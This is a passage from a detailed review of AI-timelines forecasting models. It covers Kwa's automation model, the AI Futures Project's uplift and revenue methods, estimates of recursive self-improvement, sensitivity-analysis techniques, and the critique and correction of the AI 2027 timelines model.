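- Progress on one task cannot make up for slow progress on another. If AI makes three-quarters of the work almost instantaneous, the remaining quarter still takes as long as before, and the whole project goes only four times as fast (a relationship known as Amdahl's law).

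The treatment of labour and compute has the opposite effect. In Kwa's model, research output can rise without limit given enough compute, even if labour stays the same. Lifland considers this implausible. Kwa replies that it makes little difference here, because the ratio of effective labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period he simulates.

The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032 according to the note's summary, though its list of observations gives mid-2032. A rough calculation gives autumn 2031. Kwa put the automated share at between 25% and 50% at the start of 2026. Going from the middle of that range to 99%, with a middle value for the automation velocity, takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa assumes that algorithms improve fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold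 a year and would reach the target in 5.7 years. The full model's date is about a year later, probably because compute grows more slowly after 2029.

Kwa left out superhuman research taste and superexponential growth, so a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on either. His conclusion that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it, is harder to accept. He spent about 15 hours on the whole exercise, taking his compute projection after 2030 from the AI Futures Model and many of his parameter values from other timelines models and from asking around. His model agrees with the AI Futures Model partly because of these shared inputs.

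Kwa also replaced the difficult judgement about the required horizon with estimates of what share of AI research AI systems could already automate and how quickly that share would rise. The forecast date is particularly sensitive to the second estimate. He wanted to test the model against past data, but AI did so little AI research before 2025 that there is almost no data to use.

### Coding uplift and revenue

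The AI Futures Project also wanted to depend less on time horizons. In August 2026 it added two other ways to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue. It objected to the original method because nobody knew which horizon was sufficient, and because people disagreed so strongly about superexponential growth that the same measurements could support very different dates.

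Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the modellers extrapolate the gain, uplift minus 1, and assume in their simplest version that it doubles at a steady rate:

*wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))*

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives an Automated Coder in about May 2028.

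The required level matters much less for uplift than for time horizons. The full AI Futures Model implies an uplift of 32 at the milestone, and using that figure in the formula adds less than four months to the wait. The uncertainty comes from the present uplift. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, while engineers at Anthropic reported a typical uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. With Kokotajlo's other two estimates, the wait is 44 months if the present uplift is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4.

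METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them, as participants in an earlier METR study did.

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of that rise came from one unusually capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and after correcting for it the AI Futures Project gets a doubling time of about 3.5 months. If engineers exaggerated equally in both surveys, this rate would change little. But the surveys are not quite comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because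 he gave weight to other researchers' views.

In the full model, the forecaster enters the present uplift and how fast it is rising. These two figures, and an assumption about how many coding tasks are much harder than the rest, determine how AI's share of coding grows with effective compute. The model can then calculate when AI alone would be as useful as the human programmers, so the forecaster no longer has to choose a required score.

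The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If an Automated Coder would bring in 30 times today's revenue (an illustrative figure), AI would have to gain about 22 points, which would take a year and a half at the current rate of 15 points a year.

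Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips the company sets aside for customers, as well as on capability. The modellers expect revenue growth to slow, and use median current rates of five- to sevenfold a year instead of the recent tenfold. They still have to guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would generate.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. He stressed that he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in advance. However, the methods are not fully independent, because the same few people chose the inputs and each method uses the same projections of compute and labour. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland saw the results of the simple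 uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

The modellers combine the methods in a weighted mixture, with most weight on uplift. This reduces the forecast's dependence on the required time horizon, but it won't correct an error in the projections that all three methods share.

### How strong the feedback is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how close AI development is to a self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as AI progress that keeps getting faster even when the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stay the same. AI can speed up research without causing this kind of acceleration.

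The feedback follows the same loop as in Davidson's model, from algorithms to capability to research effort and back. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

*return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1*

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If the product of the factors is below 1, an improvement in algorithms leads to further improvements, but each is proportionally smaller than the last.

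The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They use the relationship between training compute and ECI scores to estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points. To sustain the cycle, those 6.5 points must increase research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point.

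Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on how much research effort rises as models improve, so they made a rough estimate from reports of uplift. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. If uplift has since reached the fourfold level that Anthropic's engineers reported, research productivity has risen by about 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, because the engineers' estimate is likely too high and coding is only part of research. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that it appears to be getting stronger.

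The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole development process improves tenfold a year. If their other inputs stay the same, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which 9% would exceed. With the fivefold rate that Kwa uses, the threshold is about 10.5%. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort means a lower return to research, which raises the threshold.

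In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how strongly gains in AI capability speed up algorithmic progress, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also begin but not last. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can help researchers improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still use half as much as before. Algorithms may also need ever larger training runs to show their full benefit, in which case progress would slow if compute stopped growing. And AI might become very good at optimising code, where changes are easy to check, but improve more slowly at less well-defined work.

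Tests of AI agents working alone give some support to these doubts. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each further 1%. The AI models started from a highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. Improvements are hard to find in a program that is already heavily optimised, so the result may understate what AI can do on newer problems.

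Evidence from inside the companies supports acceleration more strongly. When Anthropic compared research decisions made by Claude and by its staff, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 Claude models. This comparison tests research taste more directly than the speedrun does.

None of the forecasts described here requires a self-sustaining acceleration before the milestone. In Kwa's model, algorithmic efficiency grows slower than exponentially, but AI still automates 99% of AI research in the early 2030s because compute and the human workforce keep growing. Stronger feedback would bring the date forward and, above all, shorten the takeoff that follows.

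The September estimate may already be out of date. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes a later METR report from inside Anthropic that led many forecasters to reconsider their timelines. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Zvi also expects faster progress, but still puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

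## Varying the parameters of a model

Every model described so far contains numbers that its author had to guess. A sensitivity analysis of a model's parameters shows which of these guesses strongly affect its results, though it can't make them more accurate. The simplest method needs only a few dozen runs of a model, while more powerful methods need thousands but catch effects that the simplest one misses.

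### One input at a time

In a one-at-a-time analysis, the analyst sets every input to its central value and records the date the model forecasts. The analyst then moves one input to a low value and a high value, records both dates, and resets it before changing the next. The input with the widest gap between its two dates ranks first. A model with *k* inputs needs 2*k* + 1 runs, so 67 runs cover all 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model.

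Convergence Analysis tested Epoch's Direct Approach similarly in May 2024. The model represents its uncertain inputs as distributions, so the group replaced one distribution at a time and kept the others fixed. It focused on the two inputs from the poll of Epoch's staff: the amount of convincing text required, and how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

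| Change to the model | Median date |
|---|---|
| None (human judges need 6.6 to 433 times as much text) | 2033 |
| Human judges need 5 to 100 times as much text | 2039 |
| Human judges need 2 to 5 times as much text | 2076 |
| The AI has to produce ten times as much convincing text | 2057 |

Changes in the opposite direction had much less effect, and the earliest median the group obtained was 2025. By default the model assumes that existing training runs have not produced transformative AI, so the median cannot move much earlier.

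The long delays follow from the model's equations. Only the ratio of the two inputs affects the compute requirement, because it sets how long the AI has to fool an ideal judge. To fool that judge for ten times as long, the AI has to bring its loss ten times closer to the lowest possible value. Under DeepMind's scaling law, that takes about three million times as much compute. Epoch adjusts for the looseness of its bound, which reduces the increase to about 45,000 times.

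Convergence Analysis had no strong view on which values were right and considered none of the ones it tried wildly implausible. It also found that Epoch's Python code for the same approach gave a median of 2054, 21 years later than the website's. The group suspected that the two versions used different values for these inputs and generated the compute requirement differently.

### Inputs that interact

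Adding up the effects of varying one parameter at a time can be misleading. In the earlier extrapolation from a 12-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one, a doubling time of four months gave a wait of 29.5 months.

Raising the doubling time from four months to seven adds 22.1 months to the wait. Raising the required horizon tenfold while keeping the doubling time at four months adds 13.3 months. Making both changes adds 45.4 months, ten more than the sum of their separate effects, because the higher requirement adds 3.32 doublings and each of those takes seven months instead of four. The two inputs therefore interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

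Parameters can also interact so that changing them together has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. In Crox's re-run of the Full Takeoff Model, faster growth in effective compute saved about five years on its own and a lower requirement saved eight, but together they saved about 11. Faster growth shortens the time needed for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so lowering the requirement saves less time.

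In Kokotajlo's experiments with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the effect of changing one parameter depended on the setting of another. His original settings gave an Automated Coder in 2029. Switching to a constant doubling time moved the date to 2034, and then using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. The shorter doubling time could not have moved the original date forward by the same four years, because that would have put the Automated Coder in 2025, the year he ran the model.

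An analyst could find every interaction between the inputs' high and low values by running the model with all combinations of them. This takes 256 runs for eight inputs but 8.6 billion for 33.

### Holding one input fixed while the rest vary

Random sampling covers many of these combinations with far less computation. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa fixed one parameter, drew the others at random from their ranges and took the median date. He repeated this across the parameter's whole range, then did the same for the other parameters. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on a single choice of central values.

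Two of Kwa's parameters matter much more than the rest. One is *β*, which sets how quickly further software improvements become harder. The other is the automation velocity, *v*. Kwa expresses it as 1/*v*, so a higher value means slower automation, and his range is 1.5 to 4.2. For AI to go from automating half of AI research to automating 73%, effective compute has to grow 4.5-fold at the low end of that range and 67-fold at the high end.

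The difference compounds as automation continues. Raising automation from 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range for the start of 2026, to 99% takes roughly a 2,000-fold increase in effective compute at the low end and a two-billion-fold increase at the high end.

The median date reaches 2036 only when 1/*v* exceeds 3.6. Raising *β* to 0.9, near the top of its range of 0.3 to 1, gives a median of 2034. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and a high *β*. But these are medians, so at a 1/*v* of 3.6 about half of the runs finish in 2036 or later.

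Labour's share of research output has little effect, although Kwa's range for it runs from 12% to 35%. Labour and compute both grow quickly in his model, labour because AI automates tasks and compute because companies add chips. If both triple, research output rises by the same factor whatever labour's share is. The share would matter more if one of the two stopped growing.

The analysis ranks only the inputs that Kwa varied. He used one projection of compute and one of human labour. He also fixed the initial rate of algorithmic progress at fivefold a year, although he considers the measurement of algorithmic progress one of the two main uncertainties behind timelines. The earlier rough calculation for his model put 99% automation 5.7 years away. This becomes 7.1 years with threefold progress and 4.5 years with tenfold progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite both rates, so the rate of algorithmic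 progress, which the ranking omits, could move the date by more than two and a half years.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based indices measure how much of the spread in a model's results comes from each input. Let *Y* be the date that a run produces and *X* be one of the inputs. The first-order index is

*first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)*

*Var* is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and *E[Y | X]* is the average date across runs that share a value of *X*. To calculate the top of the fraction, the analyst fixes *X*, averages the date over the other inputs, repeats this for many values of *X* and takes the variance of those averages. An index of 0.4 means learning the true value of *X* would, on average, remove 40% of the variance in the date.

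The total-effect index also counts the interactions in which *X* takes part:

*total-effect index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] ÷ Var(Y)*

The total-effect index of an input *X* measures the variance that *X* causes when every other input is fixed, averaged over many settings of those other inputs. If the inputs are independent, this index is at least as large as the first-order index, and any difference between them comes from interactions.

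In the extrapolation example, suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be four or seven months, and the required horizon is equally likely to be 2,000 or 20,000 hours. The four possible waits are 29.5, 42.8, 51.7 and 74.9 months, with a variance of about 274. The average wait is 36.2 months with the shorter doubling time and 63.3 months with the longer one. Those two averages have a variance of 184, so the doubling time has a first-order index of 184 ÷ 274, or 67.2%. The same calculation gives 30.5% for the required horizon. The remaining 2.3% comes from the interaction between the two parameters, which raises the total-effect index to 69.5% for the doubling time and 32.8% for the required horizon.

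The interaction accounts for only 2.3% of the variance, although it added ten months to the longest wait. Its share is small because the variance squares each deviation from the mean, so the largest effects dominate it. Even when the interaction share is low, an estimate of an extreme case can therefore be wrong if it adds up one-at-a-time results.

A standard sampling scheme needs *N* × (*k* + 2) runs to estimate both indices for all *k* inputs, where *N* is the number of random samples. With 1,000 samples, Kwa's model would need 10,000 runs and the AI Futures Model 35,000. The online version of the AI Futures Model takes about a second per run, according to a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, so its 35,000 runs would take roughly ten hours. Neither Kwa nor Convergence Analysis calculated these indices.

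### Runs that never reach the milestone

Variance doesn't work as a measure if AI never reaches the milestone in some runs. Those runs have no date, or an infinite one, so the average and the variance don't exist. The analyst could drop them, but then an input that sometimes prevents the milestone might seem unimportant. The analyst could instead give them an arbitrary late date, but then the ranking of inputs depends largely on the date chosen. If 90% of runs reach the milestone in 2035, recording the others as 2100 gives a variance of about 380, while recording them as 2200 gives about 2,450.

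Very late dates cause a similar problem even when every run reaches the milestone. The AI Futures Project expects compute and human labour to grow more slowly the further ahead it projects, which spreads the late dates over more years. A few runs that reach the milestone in the 2080s can then contribute more to the variance than hundreds that reach it around 2030.

It is better to record whether AI reaches the milestone by a fixed year, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average is the probability of arrival by that year, *p*, and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which always exists and never exceeds 0.25. The first-order index becomes

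*first-order index = Var(P(arrival by the chosen year | X)) ÷ (p(1 − p))*

Suppose *X* is equally likely to be low or high, and the chance of arrival by 2040 is 80% if it is low and 20% if it is high. The overall probability is then 50%, and the index is 0.09 ÷ 0.25, or 0.36. A median is usable as long as more than half of the runs reach the milestone, but it doesn't show how many never do.

An input can strongly affect the forecast for one year and barely affect it for another, so the analyst should report results for several years. Convergence Analysis reported several when it replaced the constants of DeepMind's scaling law with Epoch's newer estimates in the Python version of the Direct Approach.

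| Output | Original constants | New constants |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Probability of arrival by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Probability of arrival by 2100 | 83% | 89% |
| Median date | 2054 | 2044 |

The new constants raise the probability that AI reaches the milestone by 19 percentage points for 2050 but only 6 for 2100, since most runs reach it by 2100 with either set. With the original constants, there is a 17% probability that AI reaches the milestone after 2100 or never.

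### Rankings for the larger models

The AI Futures Project published a basic sensitivity analysis of its model and made the five most influential inputs the main sliders on its website. Discussing the analysis in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kwa identifies three inputs that strongly affect the date of the Automated Coder: the present doubling time of the time horizon, the required horizon, and the difficulty growth factor, which sets how much easier or harder successive doublings become. The analysis predates the August 2026 update, which gave most of the weight to coding uplift and so presumably made all three less influential.

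The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Kwa lists six other inputs that could stretch this period beyond six and a half years. One of them, the speed of research if coding labour were unlimited, has a 90% interval of 2 to 201, and he thinks it matters mostly because it is so uncertain. An input can rank highly because the model's output is sensitive to it, because its range is wide, or for both reasons.

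Changing inputs can also help explain how a model behaves. Kwa noticed that making successive doublings of the time horizon harder lengthened the takeoff from 2.7 years to more than 4, although the time horizon should have no direct effect after the Automated Coder arrives. One of the modellers guessed that the takeoff was slower because it started later, when compute grows more slowly, and tested this by delaying the start in two ways. Making the doublings harder put the Automated Coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044, a takeoff of four years and two months. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months put them in December 2039 and February 2044, so the takeoff was equally long.

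The modeller then acknowledged that the match between the two takeoffs is less informative than it looks. Both inputs change the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, which could also affect the takeoff by changing how efficiently AI does coding tasks when the takeoff begins. The two takeoffs would match under either explanation.

Epoch AI published a Monte Carlo analysis of the Full Takeoff Model with 10,000 samples, and a second one with a more aggressive distribution for the compute needed to automate every task. It also published a report, which it described as superficial, on the importance of each parameter. Crox's results suggest that the compute requirement deserved the extra attention, since revising it moved the date more than revising the growth rates did.

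### What a ranking leaves out

The ranges are often guesses too. Kwa describes his as basically educated guesses. His colleague David Rein preferred a range of 2.1 to 4.2 for 1/*v*, which starts higher than Kwa's. Moving the midpoint to match Rein's range adds about seven months to the rough calculation for Kwa's model. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues note critics' concern that this kind of uncertainty could dominate the whole debate. The model's calculations may do little to change the minds of people who disagree about such inputs.

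Analysts also often draw inputs independently, as Kwa did for most of his, even when some are probably correlated. The AI Futures modellers specified a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. Because of this correlation, and because some inputs affect both arrival and takeoff, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff in their model. The feedback from research taste is at least as strong as in the earlier *AI 2027* model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027.

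Kokotajlo isn't sure this pattern is right. If the milestone comes late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast. Correlated inputs also complicate the variance-based indices, because the analyst has to decide how to divide the variance that two inputs share.

A sensitivity analysis can only rank parameters that the model contains. The *AI 2027* timelines model contained an implicit assumption that software improvements would not get harder to find, which its authors only noticed later. Correcting this assumption and lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder together pushed the median forecast about two years further into the future. The rate at which improvements get harder to find is one of the two most influential inputs in Kwa's model, but a sensitivity analysis of the original *AI 2027*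 model would have missed it.

Numerical errors can also distort a ranking. In the documentation for its economic model GATE, Epoch AI warns that predictions become unreliable in some parameter ranges because the program may fail to find the best investment plan. If a small change to an input makes the predicted date jump, the cause may be this failure rather than the model's economics.

### Who tests the models

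Sarma and colleagues argue that influential forecasting models lack the independent testing standard in other fields that make high-stakes predictions. They report that outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test alternative assumptions. They call for scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling and macroeconomics, including published sensitivity analyses, attempts to break core assumptions, and comparisons of predictions with outcomes. They say the institutions that do this work should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and should include universities, governments and civil society groups.

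Convergence Analysis, Crox and Kwa have already done some of this with models they did not build. But Convergence Analysis called its work a rough review, and Kwa took many of his values from the models he was simplifying.

Coding errors are a risk. The *AI 2027* timelines model contained a bug in how it estimated the speed-up from AI between the present day and the arrival of the superhuman coder. The modellers disclosed it in December 2025, eight months after they published *AI 2027*.

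The claim seems right as long as it includes the word "systematically". Cotra and Kokotajlo gave feedback on the review by Sarma and colleagues, and both would probably know of any systematic outside test of their own models. Some doubt remains because it is hard to establish that nobody has done something, and because language models wrote most of the review's first draft, with people directing and checking the work.

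If ten hours is enough to rank every input of the AI Futures Model, computing power is not the obstacle. But that ranking would still use the modellers' own ranges for the inputs, and an independent test needs someone else to estimate those ranges.

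## Changing the structure of a model

An analyst can vary every number in a model and still miss an error in its equations. To test the equations, the analyst can replace one and run the model again, enter extreme values to see whether the output still makes sense, or compare the results with those of a model built differently. Critics and authors have done all of this with the timelines model published alongside *AI 2027*, and its forecast dates moved by years.

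### The *AI 2027* timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. An AI qualifies if the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies for each of its research engineers, and each copy finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler of their two methods extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizons. It starts in March 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was 10 working years (20,000 hours), while Jurkovic's was a month and a half (about 250 hours). The model adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems in-house than they have released. It also brings the forecast date forward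 to account for AI speeding up research.

Nobody knew whether the doubling time would stay constant, so the model chooses between three possibilities at random in each run. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave the last 10% to doublings that take 10% longer each time. With his settings, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027.

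The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from the point when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then extends the time horizon to a lower target and adds time for obstacles such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback. Lifland put more weight on this method, which gave him a median of December 2028. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch entered their own estimates and got 2032.

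The second method is a weak check on the first, because both use the same extrapolation and the same kind of speed-up from AI. The benchmark data also matter less than the method's name implies. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation uses dates that the forecasters chose by judgement, partly on the basis of the curve.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Suppose the first doubling takes *T₀* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Adding up the series gives

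*time for n doublings = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1*

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total gets closer and closer to 10 × *T₀* but never exceeds it. For a first doubling of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon after *t* months:

*horizon = 15 minutes ÷ (1 − t ÷ 45)^6.58*

The horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, around the end of 2028, and the formula gives no meaningful result after that. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030 and got a complex number.

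titotal, a computational physicist, objected that the limit doesn't depend on how capable AI is today. An absurd starting value shows the problem. The waits below are for reaching Lifland's 20,000 hours, before any speed-up from AI.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait with a constant doubling time | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
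| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Assuming that today's AI is 60 billion times worse than it is lengthens the forecast wait by 161 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only about eight months if growth is superexponential.

This is because the early doublings take up most of the 45 months. The first ten take 29 months, and all the others, however many, take less than 16. The required horizon also matters little on the superexponential curve. Raising it from Jurkovic's 250 hours to Lifland's 20,000 adds less than eight months, compared with 28 months if the doubling time is constant.

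The date therefore depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the limit would be 90 months, and at 15% it would be 30. METR's measurements give some guidance on the doubling time, but the modellers chose the 10% themselves, and the original model used it in every superexponential run. Its Monte Carlo simulations therefore left out the uncertainty about one of its most important numbers.

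A Reddit user, mambo-12345, tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the full model. The median moved to 2035, because more than half of the runs don't use the superexponential curve, but the mode, the single most likely date, was still the middle of 2026. This matters because the mode may be the date people remember. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely, and says one could debate whether that means the median or the mode for timelines.

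### How little the data rule out

titotal fitted two curves to the 11 data points METR had in spring 2025. Both curves had three parameters and grew faster than exponentially, and they fit the data almost equally well. One, the modellers' superexponential formula, reached an infinite horizon before 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030.

He then drew six curves, each with a story that could justify it, and recorded when each one reached the two forecasters' required horizons.

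| Assumption about the trend | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* superexponential curve, with speed-ups from AI | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues at a constant rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gradually, without becoming infinite | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
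| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these, and some of them need an excuse for ignoring part of the data. The exercise still shows that a good fit to past horizons is weak evidence for any particular date. The modellers agreed, and wrote that this part of the critique would have been at home on their own blog.

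The table also shows that the required horizon matters more under some assumptions than others. Lifland's requirement is met at about the same time as Jurkovic's on the first curve, but four years after it on METR's long-run trend.

### The case for superexponential growth

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), the modellers defended superexponential growth and said they should have given it more than a 45% chance.

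They answer the nanosecond test by arguing that how fast the horizon doubles should depend on how capable AI is, not on the date. A world where AI had a 15-nanosecond horizon would be much further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. Following the 10% rule backwards gives a doubling time of about 196 months at that point. AI would then need about 159 years just to reach 15 minutes, whereas the original test gave a delay of only eight months.

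That handles the absurd case, but not ordinary errors in measuring the present horizon. If METR reported every horizon at twice its true value, it would still correctly measure a doubling time of 4.5 months. Correcting the error would delay the milestone by less than a month on the superexponential curve.

The modellers' main argument for the curve is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

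It is not obvious that a very capable AI would have an infinite horizon, because its success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer. Lifland considers a company's own programmers, sped up 100-fold. They could attempt a task 100 times in the time allowed for it. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and they could recognise a success, they would complete the task about 87% of the time. That is above the 80% threshold at any task length, so their horizon would be infinite.

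titotal doesn't accept that horizons should become infinite. He also pointed out that the original write-up mentioned this argument without endorsing it. The modellers have since come to endorse it, but it says little about when growth starts to accelerate. A trend could stay close to exponential until horizons reached several years and only then bend upwards, in which case the assumption would have little effect on a forecast for the next few years.

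The modellers also argue that short tasks mostly require specialised knowledge, which differs from one task to the next, while long tasks all draw on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. On this view, an improvement in these skills helps with many long tasks at once. titotal thinks the opposite is at least as plausible for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for a week's work than for a year's.

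Lifland's intuition is that the acceleration becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He first estimated how hard successive doublings would be, then worked out what his estimates implied for the formula. They suggested that the formula speeds up growth too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He tried other formulas, found none that was both better and about as simple, and kept the original.

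*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a later article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that horizons are already growing superexponentially for large software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI that keeps noticing and fixing its own mistakes can, in principle, work on such a task for as long as it takes. The article adds that AI still has poor judgement and trouble recognising its errors on many other kinds of task. A superhuman coder would have to do those tasks too.

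### What the modellers corrected

titotal also ran the model backwards. A good model of how AI speeds up research should give sensible values for the past, but this one put the speed of progress in 2022 at about 0.6 times the speed without AI. That would mean AI assistants had slowed researchers down, which nobody involved believed.

The cause was the bug mentioned earlier. In 2025 AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.1, and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to speed it up by a factor of 8.5. For the point halfway between the two, the code took the geometric mean of these factors, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. Fixing the bug made the median nine months later.

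With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fitted past horizons much better than in titotal's graph, while the constant doubling time fitted worse. The modellers described this as luck, since they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it. They give less weight to the oldest measurements, because the very short tasks behind them differ from the rest.

Lifland had already changed the model in May 2025, mostly at the suggestion of another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland and Jurkovic list how far each change moved the median of the simpler method:

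- Making software improvements harder to find as research advances added 13 months.
- Letting superexponential growth begin at longer horizons, instead of only at the start of a run, added five months.
- Allowing for uncertainty about how much AI progress comes from software added three months.
- Letting the 10% vary added one month, which is within the random error of the simulations.

The last result is compatible with titotal's claim that the 10% is one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland spread the values around roughly the same centre, so earlier dates in some runs offset later dates in others. Moving the centre would have had a much larger effect.

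Together, the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The modellers paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and withdrew one of their own arguments for superexponential growth, which relied on the shrinking delay between training a system and releasing it. titotal had shown that correcting for this delay would probably make recent growth look slower.

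### Whether a flawed model should guide decisions

titotal concluded that people shouldn't make important decisions on the basis of a model like this. In physics, he wrote, a model first needs a strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data, and he thought this one had neither. He recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty, and advised against anything that would turn out very badly if the forecast were wrong.

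The modellers reply that people can't avoid making assumptions about timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to weigh a high cost now against benefits spread over a career. Ignoring AI amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. They think the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model is better. They compare their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though no game predicts the course of a real war.

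They agree with titotal about robust plans but think "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to act on. The phrase could mean spreading the probability of AGI evenly over the next thousand years, which leaves about 1% for the next decade. It could also mean taking seriously the short timelines of people who work at AI companies.

The strength of this defence depends on the decision the forecast is used for. Correcting the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55% to 30% makes no difference to someone who only needed to know whether it was a serious possibility, but it reverses the answer for someone whose plans depended on whether it was more likely than not. titotal's complaint is strongest where readers took the graphs as evidence for a particular year. One widely shared graph of the superexponential trend did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative.

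### The difficulty growth factor

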